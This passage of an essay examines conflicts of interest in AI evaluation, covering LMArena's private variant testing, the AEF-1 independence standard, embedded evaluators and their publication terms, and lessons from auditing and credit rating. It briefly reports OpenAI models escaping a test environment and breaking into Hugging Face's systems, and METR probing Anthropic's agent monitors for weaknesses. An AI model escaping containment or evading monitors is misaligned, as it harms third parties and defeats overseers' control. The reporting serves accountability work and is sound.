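The result shows that the data is valuable, but the conclusion goes too far. MMLU doesn't test conversation, so a model could become much better at answering people's questions without scoring higher on it. A different test of open-ended answers would have been a fairer comparison. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* also correctly objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of questions and a language model as judge, so the 112 percent gain doesn't directly measure performance on the live leaderboard. On the rating scale, raising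 the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent against the same opponent would be a gain of about 200 points, and the team didn't show that human voters would reward the training that much.

LMArena also argued, in a 2025 introduction to the site, that no model could prepare for its prompts because around 70 percent of them are fresh each month. But that leaves about 30 percent that are not. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the questions Cohere received in December 2024 came back word for word in January. Even new questions tend to resemble old ones, so training on one month's conversations still helps a model prepare for the next month's.

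### Why the best of many scores is too high

Private testing can raise a rating even if the developer learns nothing from the data. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each with a true rating of 1200, and each version gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Luck alone will typically move a version's share of wins about 1.6 percentage points away from 50 percent, because 0.5 / √1000 = 0.016. Near an even match, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so each measured rating has a standard error of about 11 points.

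Some versions will therefore score 1190 and others 1210, and the developer publishes the highest. The largest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2 standard errors above the middle:

expected published rating = 1200 + 2 × 11 = 1222

A competitor that enters a single model with a true rating of 1210 can expect to score 1210, so it will usually rank lower even though its model is better.

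The expected gain depends on how many versions the developer tries and how many votes each one gets:

| Equally good versions tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They entered the same Cohere model twice without telling LMArena, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from noise. The team also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

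### LMArena's reply

The paper's simulated gains were easier to criticize. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another, which cannot both be right for the same simulation. LMArena pointed out that the size of the gain depended on how much the team assumed the variants would differ, an assumption that did not come from the site's data. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, so there is little disagreement left about the gain from luck alone.

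LMArena added that the gain fades as new votes come in, which is also correct. If the published rating averages 1,000 votes that favored the model by chance with 2,000 new ones, a 22-point advantage shrinks to about 7. But a model gets most of its publicity at launch, when the advantage is largest.

New votes will not remove an advantage that comes from real differences between the variants. If voters like the friendlier tone of one of the 27, that variant will keep its lead. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site has helped the developer find the version people prefer. That is fair, and such a model may well be more pleasant to use. But a competitor that tested only one version might have missed an equally popular one of its own.

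For LMArena's ranking, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please human voters. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and that the site was changing its rules as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves.

Both sides are partly right about whether private testing was secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had written publicly that it worked with open-source and commercial developers on preview testing. But in its reply, LMArena promised a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests the existing one did not. LMArena also said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models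 for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

Part of the dispute was about definitions. LMArena objected that the paper put open models at 8.8 percent of the leaderboard, when the true figure was 40.9 percent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues maintained their criticism of private testing in the NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Its abstract still describes the practice as undisclosed and reports 27 private variants, although it attributes them to "one provider" and no longer names Meta. The team had asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit the number of variants, perhaps to three at a time. LMArena accepted neither proposal. It agreed to list retired models and, if it had tested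 more than ten variants in parallel, to label new scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

### A leaderboard that sells to the developers it ranks

In September 2025 LMArena started a paid service called AI Evaluations. According to LMArena, customers get detailed analysis of how their models perform with the site's visitors, representative samples of the feedback, and guaranteed delivery times. The company promised to rank all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest".

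The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the service was bringing in $30 million a year by December and $100 million a year by June 2026. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive, said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale. Those companies pay most of their experts, whereas Arena's voters are volunteers. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos thanked the voters for 82 million votes and told them that their votes were guiding AI towards their values.

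Investors have put several hundred million dollars into LMArena. The company announced that Felicis and the University of California's investment office led a $150 million round in January 2026. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led a second round in October, which valued the company at $3.1 billion. Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, and Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, so both firms have backed developers that LMArena ranks. Nothing suggests that either has tried to influence a rating.

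How Arena charges probably matters more than who owns it. Customers pay for what they use, and Sacra, which analyses private companies, notes that this ties Arena's growth to how actively developers test and release models. A cap on private variants would therefore cost Arena money. Arena allowed private testing long before anyone paid for it, but the revenue now gives the company a reason to keep the policy.

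Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple variants and receive the results privately, but it is better than the early 2025 rules in several ways. Arena now marks the score of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and has dropped the old threshold of ten variants. A developer that wants a score on launch day, before the model is generally available, must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses what happened with Llama 4. Arena also publishes its ranking software and some of its data so that outsiders can check the calculations.

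But outsiders still can't find out how many versions a developer tried before the one on the leaderboard, so they can't tell how much of its score is due to luck. At least 20 percent of comparisons must be between public models, so up to 80 percent can include an unreleased one. The written rules on sharing data have become looser. In 2025 LMArena said it would give the developer of an unreleased model samples of up to 20 percent of the votes. In its 2026 policy, Arena says it shares conversation data with such developers "to help them improve their models" and mentions no limit. SEAL Showdown, Scale's competing leaderboard, does have a 60-day delay on sales of similar data.

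This can affect the ranking even if Arena offers every developer exactly the same terms. A large developer with 20 candidate models and the money to test them all will collect more conversations than a university group with one model, learn more about what voters like, and have more scores to choose from. Its next model will probably rank higher, partly because it is better and partly because the developer has had more practice at appealing to Arena's voters.

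In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed that the site release all its data to everyone. This would help small developers more than a cap on variants would, since they could train on the same conversations as Google and OpenAI. It would also make tuning models to Arena's voters easier for everyone, and Arena would have to give away some of what its customers now pay for.

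## AEF-1 and the evaluators' own rules on independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of research organisations, released AEF-1 in December 2025, eleven months after Epoch AI disclosed the terms of its FrontierMath contract with OpenAI. The standard sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their results.

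*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) names the Forum's eight founding members: Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND, Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). It adds that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. Transluce, a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Scale AI, Mercor, Surge AI and Arena were not among the founding members.

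### What AEF-1 requires

Much of the standard is about working conditions. In Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally they can also examine its inner workings. They also need enough time and computing power to explore, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. These conditions guard against a developer that obstructs an evaluation it doesn't want. A data supplier that writes its own benchmark and publishes when it likes could easily meet most of them.

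Three requirements deal with conflicts of interest more directly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique of the standard, quotes two of them. Under requirement 2.2, the system provider (the company whose model is being tested) must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Under 2.4, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". More specific items under 2.4 cover equity stakes and staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor. Under 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict of interest policy.

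A customer can provide a third of a company's income without having any control over how the company is run. Requirement 2.2 also refers to control that the developer exercised, so a developer that could ruin an evaluator by leaving, but never threatened to leave, would arguably not breach it.

AEF-1 apparently allows evaluators to take income from AI developers as long as they disclose and manage it. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* suggests that Transluce reads the standard this way. The policy, which Transluce designed to be consistent with requirement 2.3, lets it take money from developers, including payment for evaluation services or products, as long as it discloses this. Transluce chairs the Forum, so its reading is some evidence of what the standard means.

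### The stricter rule for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter about embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The letter had more than 100 signatories at first and later more than 200. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the chief executives of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, two companies that publish model rankings.

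The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further than AEF-1 on commercial ties. Under its conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them from inside, and those organisations should not have "other significant commercial business with them" or accept any reward that depends on their findings. A developer may therefore pay for the evaluation itself, but an evaluator that also sells the developer training data has other business with it.

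The hypothetical company D, which earns 30 percent of its revenue from selling training data to developer X and none from developer Y, illustrates how much the two texts differ.

| What D does | Under AEF-1 | Under the open letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks X and Y on a public leaderboard | Permitted if X does not control D and D discloses the sales | Outside its scope |
| Evaluates X from inside | Same as above | Excluded |
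| Evaluates Y from inside | Permitted, but D should disclose its sales to Y's competitor | Excluded if "them" means all frontier developers |
| Sells a minority stake to X, then evaluates X from inside | Depends on whether the stake gives X control; D must disclose it | Excluded anyway because of the data sales |

The third row depends on what the signatories meant by "them". They used the word for frontier AI companies in general, which read literally would bar D from working inside any such company. They may have meant only the company that hosts the evaluator. Mercor counts the top five AI labs among its users, so on the literal reading it could not be an embedded evaluator at any frontier AI company. Even on the narrower reading, it could do that work at hardly any leading developer.

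The letter also does not define "significant" or give a threshold for it. Thirty percent of revenue would qualify on any sensible reading, but other cases are less clear because a contract that is trivial for one party can be large for the other.

It makes sense to be stricter about embedded evaluators than about leaderboards, because an embedded evaluator sees evidence that almost nobody else can see, and readers have little to check its conclusions against. Readers of D's leaderboard can at least compare it with other rankings, and if D disclosed its sales to X, they could discount a narrow win for X. But the same reasoning applies, less strongly, to a leaderboard with private questions, where readers would learn from the disclosure that D had an interest but not whether that interest had influenced the ranking.

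Even disclosure alone would improve on some current practice. Meta, for example, did not mention its stake in Scale alongside the FORTRESS results. Scale might satisfy requirement 2.2 because Meta's shares carry no votes, but it would have had to disclose the stake under 2.4. However, that duty falls on the evaluator, Scale, and the developer, Meta, wrote this report. Transluce's own policy addresses this gap by requiring developers to disclose when they have paid for one of its evaluations, including when they cite it to regulators.

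### Where evaluators get their money

Transluce also publishes what share of its revenue comes from developers and their employees. In 2025, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees made up 6 percent of its revenue, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32 percent. It received nothing directly from the developers, and as of November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations.

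The 32 percent is slightly more than the share of income company D gets from developer X, but X can cancel a contract if it dislikes its grade, whereas Anthropic's management does not control what its employees do with their own money. Some of these donors may want more outside scrutiny of their employer. AVERI has taken similar donations, and The Decoder quotes its director, Miles Brundage, as saying that the donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. Still, employees who hold shares in their company lose money if a damning evaluation hurts it, and a non-profit that gets about a third of its income from them has a reason to care what they think.

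Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when the donation was made. The 32 percent would therefore exclude someone who left Anthropic a month before donating and kept their shares, as well as an outside investor in Anthropic. As a result, the figure could understate how much of Transluce's money comes from people with a stake in the companies it tests.

Transluce also bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems. This includes interests held through a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependent. With each set of findings, it says whether the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees have funded Transluce. This comes close to the Financial Incentive Statement that Bansal and Maini proposed. Mercor and Surge could publish the same kind of percentages for their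 customers, perhaps in ranges to protect contract terms.

METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies and has taken no funding from the companies themselves. However, it uses a significant amount of free access to their models, for engineering and research as well as evaluations. Evaluators need access to a model to test it, but free access is worth money, and the developer can withdraw it.

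### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR tried the embedded approach first. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Even on site, they did not see everything they needed, because they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

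In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators. The arrangements that followed tested the letter's rule on commercial ties almost immediately.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to the headline of an earlier report that Stan links to, Anthropic is paying the firm and conceded in its own announcement that this is not how things should work. The letter would allow the payment if it doesn't depend on the findings. The business partnership that Accenture announced with Anthropic in December 2025, to help companies adopt Claude, is more of a problem. It looks like the kind of "other significant commercial business" that the signatories wanted to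 rule out.

Anthropic's own test is looser. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that it could lose all its Anthropic business with little effect, so it could pass this test while failing the letter's. Company D would probably fail both. Anthropic's test has some logic, since a firm that does not need a customer can more easily risk displeasing it. But the Accenture employees who sell Claude services may need Anthropic much more than Accenture as a whole does.

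The same update announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. If several evaluators examine the same risks and publish separately, readers can compare their findings, so a tie between Anthropic and any one evaluator is less worrying. The signatories of the open letter also asked for this, and wanted evaluators to be free to explain where they disagree.

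In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire has a shareholder that could benefit from a bad report on OpenAI. Goodfire might also take extra care to appear fair to OpenAI because of that stake. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

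### Who decides what evaluators publish

An evaluator with no commercial ties could still mislead readers if the developer decides which findings the evaluator can publish. Reuters reported on 13 October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. According to Stan's summary of the story, two people familiar with the talks said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, out of concern for trade secrets. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

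OpenAI and Anthropic both disputed parts of this. OpenAI told Reuters that it was not asking to approve entire reports, and that it usually removes confidential details and lets reviewers disclose any large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work.

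A week later, METR published a review that complicates Anthropic's answer. METR had worked with Anthropic on several earlier reviews. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither right, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced its new policy, and they expected the terms for later work to be different. Anthropic may therefore have described its behaviour towards METR fairly, but its formal rights went further than that behaviour.

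METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was produced under the newer terms. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

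These redactions may well be compatible with the open letter, whose signatories accept redactions that protect critical intellectual property interests. Readers of METR's report know roughly what was removed, which is much better than not knowing that anything was. They still have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence, much of which METR acknowledged had several plausible interpretations.

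In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can at least tell readers which accounting rules a company followed, but an evaluator without agreed rules has to show the evidence, or readers have only an expert's opinion to rely on.

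Charnock and colleagues propose detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and the evaluator would say whether the removed parts matter to its conclusions. This would prevent a developer from hiding a finding just because it is unflattering, as long as someone else decides what counts as sensitive.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

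Joe Bak-Coleman, the critic who quoted AEF-1's requirements, began *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (published in late November 2026) by counting the Forum's twelve members and tracing their connections to the AI industry. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would feel about a group called "Cleaner Futures" that evaluated oil companies on similar terms.

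He did not show that any of these ties had changed a result, and he said explicitly that he was criticising the structure, not anyone's intentions. In the auditors' terms, his complaint is about independence in appearance. Acting on it would be difficult in practice because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do so at the companies that build them. Excluding them all would leave evaluators who are easier to trust but who have less of this expertise and so are easier to fool.

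Some people involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published his second post on 3 December. He found that the 19-page document had 39 references, about a third of them to its authors' own work, and did not engage with the research on conflicts of interest in other fields. He noted that the medical journal editors' policy, by comparison, is about a page long.

His strongest objection is to the checklist's employment question, which asks whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the provider last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

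Bak-Coleman found an example in the completed checklist in METR's November report on Anthropic. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, although one evaluator had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR appears to have volunteered information that the checklist did not cover. He also names a METR contributor who had recently left OpenAI before working on a report that evaluated the company, and says that this does not appear in that report's checklist.

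The general wording of requirement 2.4 is broader than the question, and an evaluator who took it seriously would disclose a job offer from the company under evaluation, since that is plainly a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. But a checklist is meant to catch what people forget or talk themselves out of mentioning, so this one needs a question about past and prospective work. METR's own policy already has a better test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

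Disclosing a pending job offer might not be enough to protect an evaluator's independence. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts, though mainly to stop people from taking trade secrets to a rival. A similar period before evaluators could join a company they had just assessed would also protect their independence.

Bak-Coleman is also right that requirement 2.2 does not bar control by a competitor, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. The requirement to disclose equity stakes covers part of this gap, and would apply to Goodfire if Anthropic is still a shareholder. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology go further in their joint rules for people who write treatment guidelines. Someone with a tie to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluation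 team could similarly let someone with such a tie give technical advice but not decide the findings.

He gives the example of a founder who transfers his shares in an AI company to his sister and then sets up an organisation to evaluate that company. The standard addresses direct equity held by a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependent, and a sister is normally none of these. The general duty to disclose would again cover the case in principle. The standard has to limit which relatives count, but siblings seem close enough to include.

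His objection about donors applies to both AEF-1 and Transluce's figures. A charity or wealthy donor can hold a large stake in an AI company and fund its evaluator, and the evaluator's disclosures may not show the stake. Transluce's percentages would not reflect the stake unless the donor worked for a developer or was an affiliated body such as the OpenAI Foundation. An evaluator could, with little effort, ask its largest donors about such holdings and publish the answers.

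The remaining objection is that developers control future access, which gives an evaluator that wants to return a reason to be lenient, even if nobody has threatened it. Adan and colleagues make a related point about AEF-1, which sets conditions for a particular evaluation and assumes that the evaluator already has enough access to carry it out. They would also ask whether evaluators can keep working across several model releases, and whether they can test a system aggressively without risking their access.

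To address this, the open letter calls for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The funding would help an evaluator survive the loss of a client, but it would not get the evaluator hired again, because a developer that picks someone else next year can always say it wanted different expertise. Data suppliers could lose their contracts in the same way, and they have more money at stake.

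## Remedies taken from auditing, credit rating and pollution control

Auditors, credit rating agencies and pollution inspectors have all made money from the companies they judge, and regulators have tried several ways to keep that money from affecting the results. These remedies range in severity from separating staff within the judging firm to having someone else run the test. Nobody wrote these rules for AI, but their implications are fairly easy to work out for company D, which earns 30 percent of its revenue from selling training data to developer X and ranks X against developer Y.

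### Internal walls

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, oversees the main agencies. Its Rule 17g-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021) allows an agency to have some conflicts of interest, such as taking payment from the company it rates or selling that company other services, if it discloses them and has written policies for managing them.

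The rule forbids other conflicts outright. An agency cannot issue a rating requested by a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its net revenue in the previous year, or rate a company in which it directly owns shares. The SEC's 2009 *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* also banned agencies from rating securities that their own staff helped to design. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank could ask an agency which mix of loans would earn the top rating, and the agency would then rate the product it had helped to design. In 2014 the SEC also barred rating analysts from taking part in sales or marketing.

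With a similar wall at D, the people who grade models would not write training data. A separate team would write the test prompts without seeing what D has for sale, and D would search its products for near copies of those prompts. Salespeople would learn the scores when the public did, and nobody on the leaderboard team would get a bonus that depended on data sales. The ban on rating what you helped design would also stop D from telling X which data would raise X's rank on D's leaderboard. Surge comes close to giving this kind of advice in its sales process.

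The 10 percent limit would affect much of the industry. In 2024, Google provided more than 10 percent of Scale's revenue, and Meta more than 10 percent of Surge's. Mercor gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from makers of foundation models, so it would need at least ten such customers of similar size to keep them all under the limit. But the limit covers only ratings that a client requested. D could not test X's model at X's request, but it could still rank X on a leaderboard that nobody commissioned.

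The ownership ban has a similar gap. It stops an agency from owning part of a company it rates, whereas Meta, the company being ranked, owns part of Scale. Another clause stops an agency from rating a company that controls it, but Meta's shares in Scale carry no voting rights.

A less well-known rule, which may be the most useful one to copy, requires each credit rating agency to send the SEC a yearly list of its 20 largest customers and the net revenue from each, across all products and services. The list covers much of what Bansal and Maini's Financial Incentive Statement would need to contain. However, the agency can ask the SEC to keep the list confidential, so the rule mainly helps the regulator. Readers of D's leaderboard would need a public version.

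Most of the evidence on internal walls comes from cases in which they failed. According to the SEC (2020), analysts who rated asset-backed securities at Morningstar Credit Ratings also marketed to prospective clients for more than a year from mid-2015. Morningstar paid $3.5 million to settle the case. The law firm King & Spalding noted that it was the first agency charged under the rule separating ratings from sales. Prentice wrote for Reuters that such cases were rare. Morningstar said that nobody had alleged any effect on its ratings.

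The case against S&P Global Ratings is more instructive because S&P did separate its commercial staff from its analysts. The two groups had to send messages to each other through the compliance department, an arrangement that *S&P Global fined $2.5M over conflict of interest lapses* (Appel, 2022) describes as "chaperoned". The SEC (2022) found that in August 2017, commercial staff pressed the analysts several times in five days over the rating of a mortgage security. They used the proper channel, but some of their emails still contained sales considerations, according to PLANADVISER's *S&P Global Settles Mortgage-backed Security Case with SEC*. They urged the analysts to "find a way" to match what S&P had earlier indicated to the client. The separation did not stop the pressure, but it left a written record, and S&P reported itself.

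Even the simple revenue limit needs someone to enforce it. AIMA's *Recent SEC Case Highlights Concern for Conflicts in Obtaining Ratings* describes how a smaller agency, Egan-Jones, kept rating a client that had supplied at least 10 percent of its revenue. Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty to settle that charge and another. These cases show that agencies break the rules and that the SEC sometimes catches them, but not that ratings became more accurate after the SEC introduced the rules. Nobody has the SEC's power to demand emails from D, so outsiders would largely have to trust D's word that it was maintaining a wall.

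Walls are also expensive and hard to define. Michael Piwowar, an SEC commissioner who voted against the 2014 rules, said the sales ban set "an impossible standard for compliance", according to Treasury & Risk's *Credit Raters Face New SEC Rules* (2014). His objection was reasonable, since almost any remark about a client's importance could count as a sales consideration. D's largest expense would be a second pool of experts. D could probably find enough lawyers, but research mathematicians would be much harder to find. A wall also wouldn't remove any assumptions that D's writers and graders share about what makes a good answer.

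### A ban on selling other services

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron had been hiding debts in partnerships outside its main accounts, and it went bankrupt in December 2001. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that Andersen looked the other way to avoid upsetting a valuable client. This common reading is plausible, but the consulting fees may not have been decisive, because an audit worth $25 million a year was already a good reason to keep Enron happy.

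Section 201 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars accounting firms from selling certain services to companies whose accounts they audit. The banned services include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets, running the internal audit and acting as management. A firm can still give an audit client tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance, and it can sell consulting to companies it does not audit.

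Bookkeeping shows the reasoning most clearly. An accountant who records a loan as income and then audits the accounts has to find her own mistake and tell the client. Even if she is honest, she probably still believes the entry is right, because she thought so when she made it.

D faces the same self-review threat when it sells X legal training data and then tests X's model on law, because its lawyers would be looking for mistakes in their own idea of a good memo. The comparison with bookkeeping is inexact because D's data is only one of many influences on the model. If D had sold X only labelled street scenes, testing the model on law would involve hardly any self-review, though D would still have a financial interest in keeping X as a customer.

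Section 201 applies client by client, which makes it difficult to transfer to leaderboards. An accounting firm can audit Ford while advising General Motors because the audit does not rank the two companies. A data vendor barred from testing its customers would have to leave them off its leaderboard, and it would still have a reason to score their competitors harshly. Such a ban would leave Mercor with few important AI developers to rank.

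Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether consulting fees weakened audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found that companies paying their auditor relatively more for other services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. These companies also made larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can adjust to raise or lower profits. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, accounted better for each company's performance and found that the link with accruals largely disappeared.

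Other studies looked at audit failures more directly. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined companies in financial trouble and found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less willing than others to warn that such a company might not survive. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) found no consistent link between later corrections to a company's accounts and the fees its auditor received for designing information systems or running internal audits, two of the services that Congress had just banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor knew them better. Koivula and Tlaie write that research on auditing shows a systematic bias towards management, but these studies do not support so strong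 a claim.

Credit rating is a closer parallel, and the evidence there is less reassuring. Indian regulators made rating agencies disclose what they earned from each client for services other than ratings. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, found that agencies gave higher ratings to companies that bought such services, and that the effect was larger when the companies paid more. Among companies with the same rating, those that had bought other services defaulted more often, which suggests that the agencies had been too generous to these clients, rather than knowing them better and correctly judging them to be safe. A data supplier is in a similar position because its customers pay it mostly for something other than the grade. Unlike the agencies, it has several competing customers on the same ranking, which should restrain it somewhat.

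The accounting firms survived their ban because companies have to buy audits. D's leaderboard brings in little or no money of its own. If a similar ban made D choose between ranking X and selling to X, D would almost certainly close the leaderboard, so the ban would remove the conflict mostly by ending the test.

### Separating who pays from who chooses

Most rating agencies work under an arrangement called issuer-pays, in which the company selling a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Before 2008, a bank that failed to get the top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency could go to another, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial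 Crisis Inquiry Commission's report (2011). The ratings were also wrong because the agencies' models had badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country.

Developers do not hire D to run its leaderboard, so they cannot shop for a grade in quite this way. But when they launch a model, they can choose to quote the benchmarks on which it scores well, which gives the suppliers of those benchmarks free publicity.

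In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it. The best evidence on assigning evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must have an annual environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

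Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules, leaving the other 240 in the ordinary system. The new rules made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
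- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, higher than plants had usually paid.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' readings earned more.

The engineers also visited plants in the ordinary system, which let Duflo and colleagues check the auditors' reports there. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of their readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

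Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the most polluting plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Honest reports therefore reduced pollution partly because a regulator with legal powers was reading them.

The trial cannot show which of the changes mattered, because every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the possibility of a repeat measurement. The accuracy bonus was added a year later, which allows a comparison between the two years, but auditors might have improved in the second year anyway as they got used to the system. It is quite possible that repeat measurements caused most of the improvement, since auditors are less likely to invent a reading that an engineer may soon check. A fund that assigned and paid evaluators but never rechecked their results might therefore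 not repeat the trial's success.

Under such a scheme, a fund would pick D at random to test X's model, pay D a fixed fee and have someone else repeat part of the test. D could no longer gain future testing work by pleasing X. But D would still earn 30 percent of its revenue from selling training data to X, because the fund would replace only X's payment for the test. The Gujarat remedy was designed for auditors who earn their living from auditing, and it would help little with a data supplier unless it also limited the supplier's other business with the company whose model it tests.

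Repeat tests would also reveal less than they did in Gujarat, where a second engineer could measure the same chimney and get a number that did not depend on anyone's taste. A second evaluator who applied D's rubric would reproduce any slant in it.

### Public custody of the test

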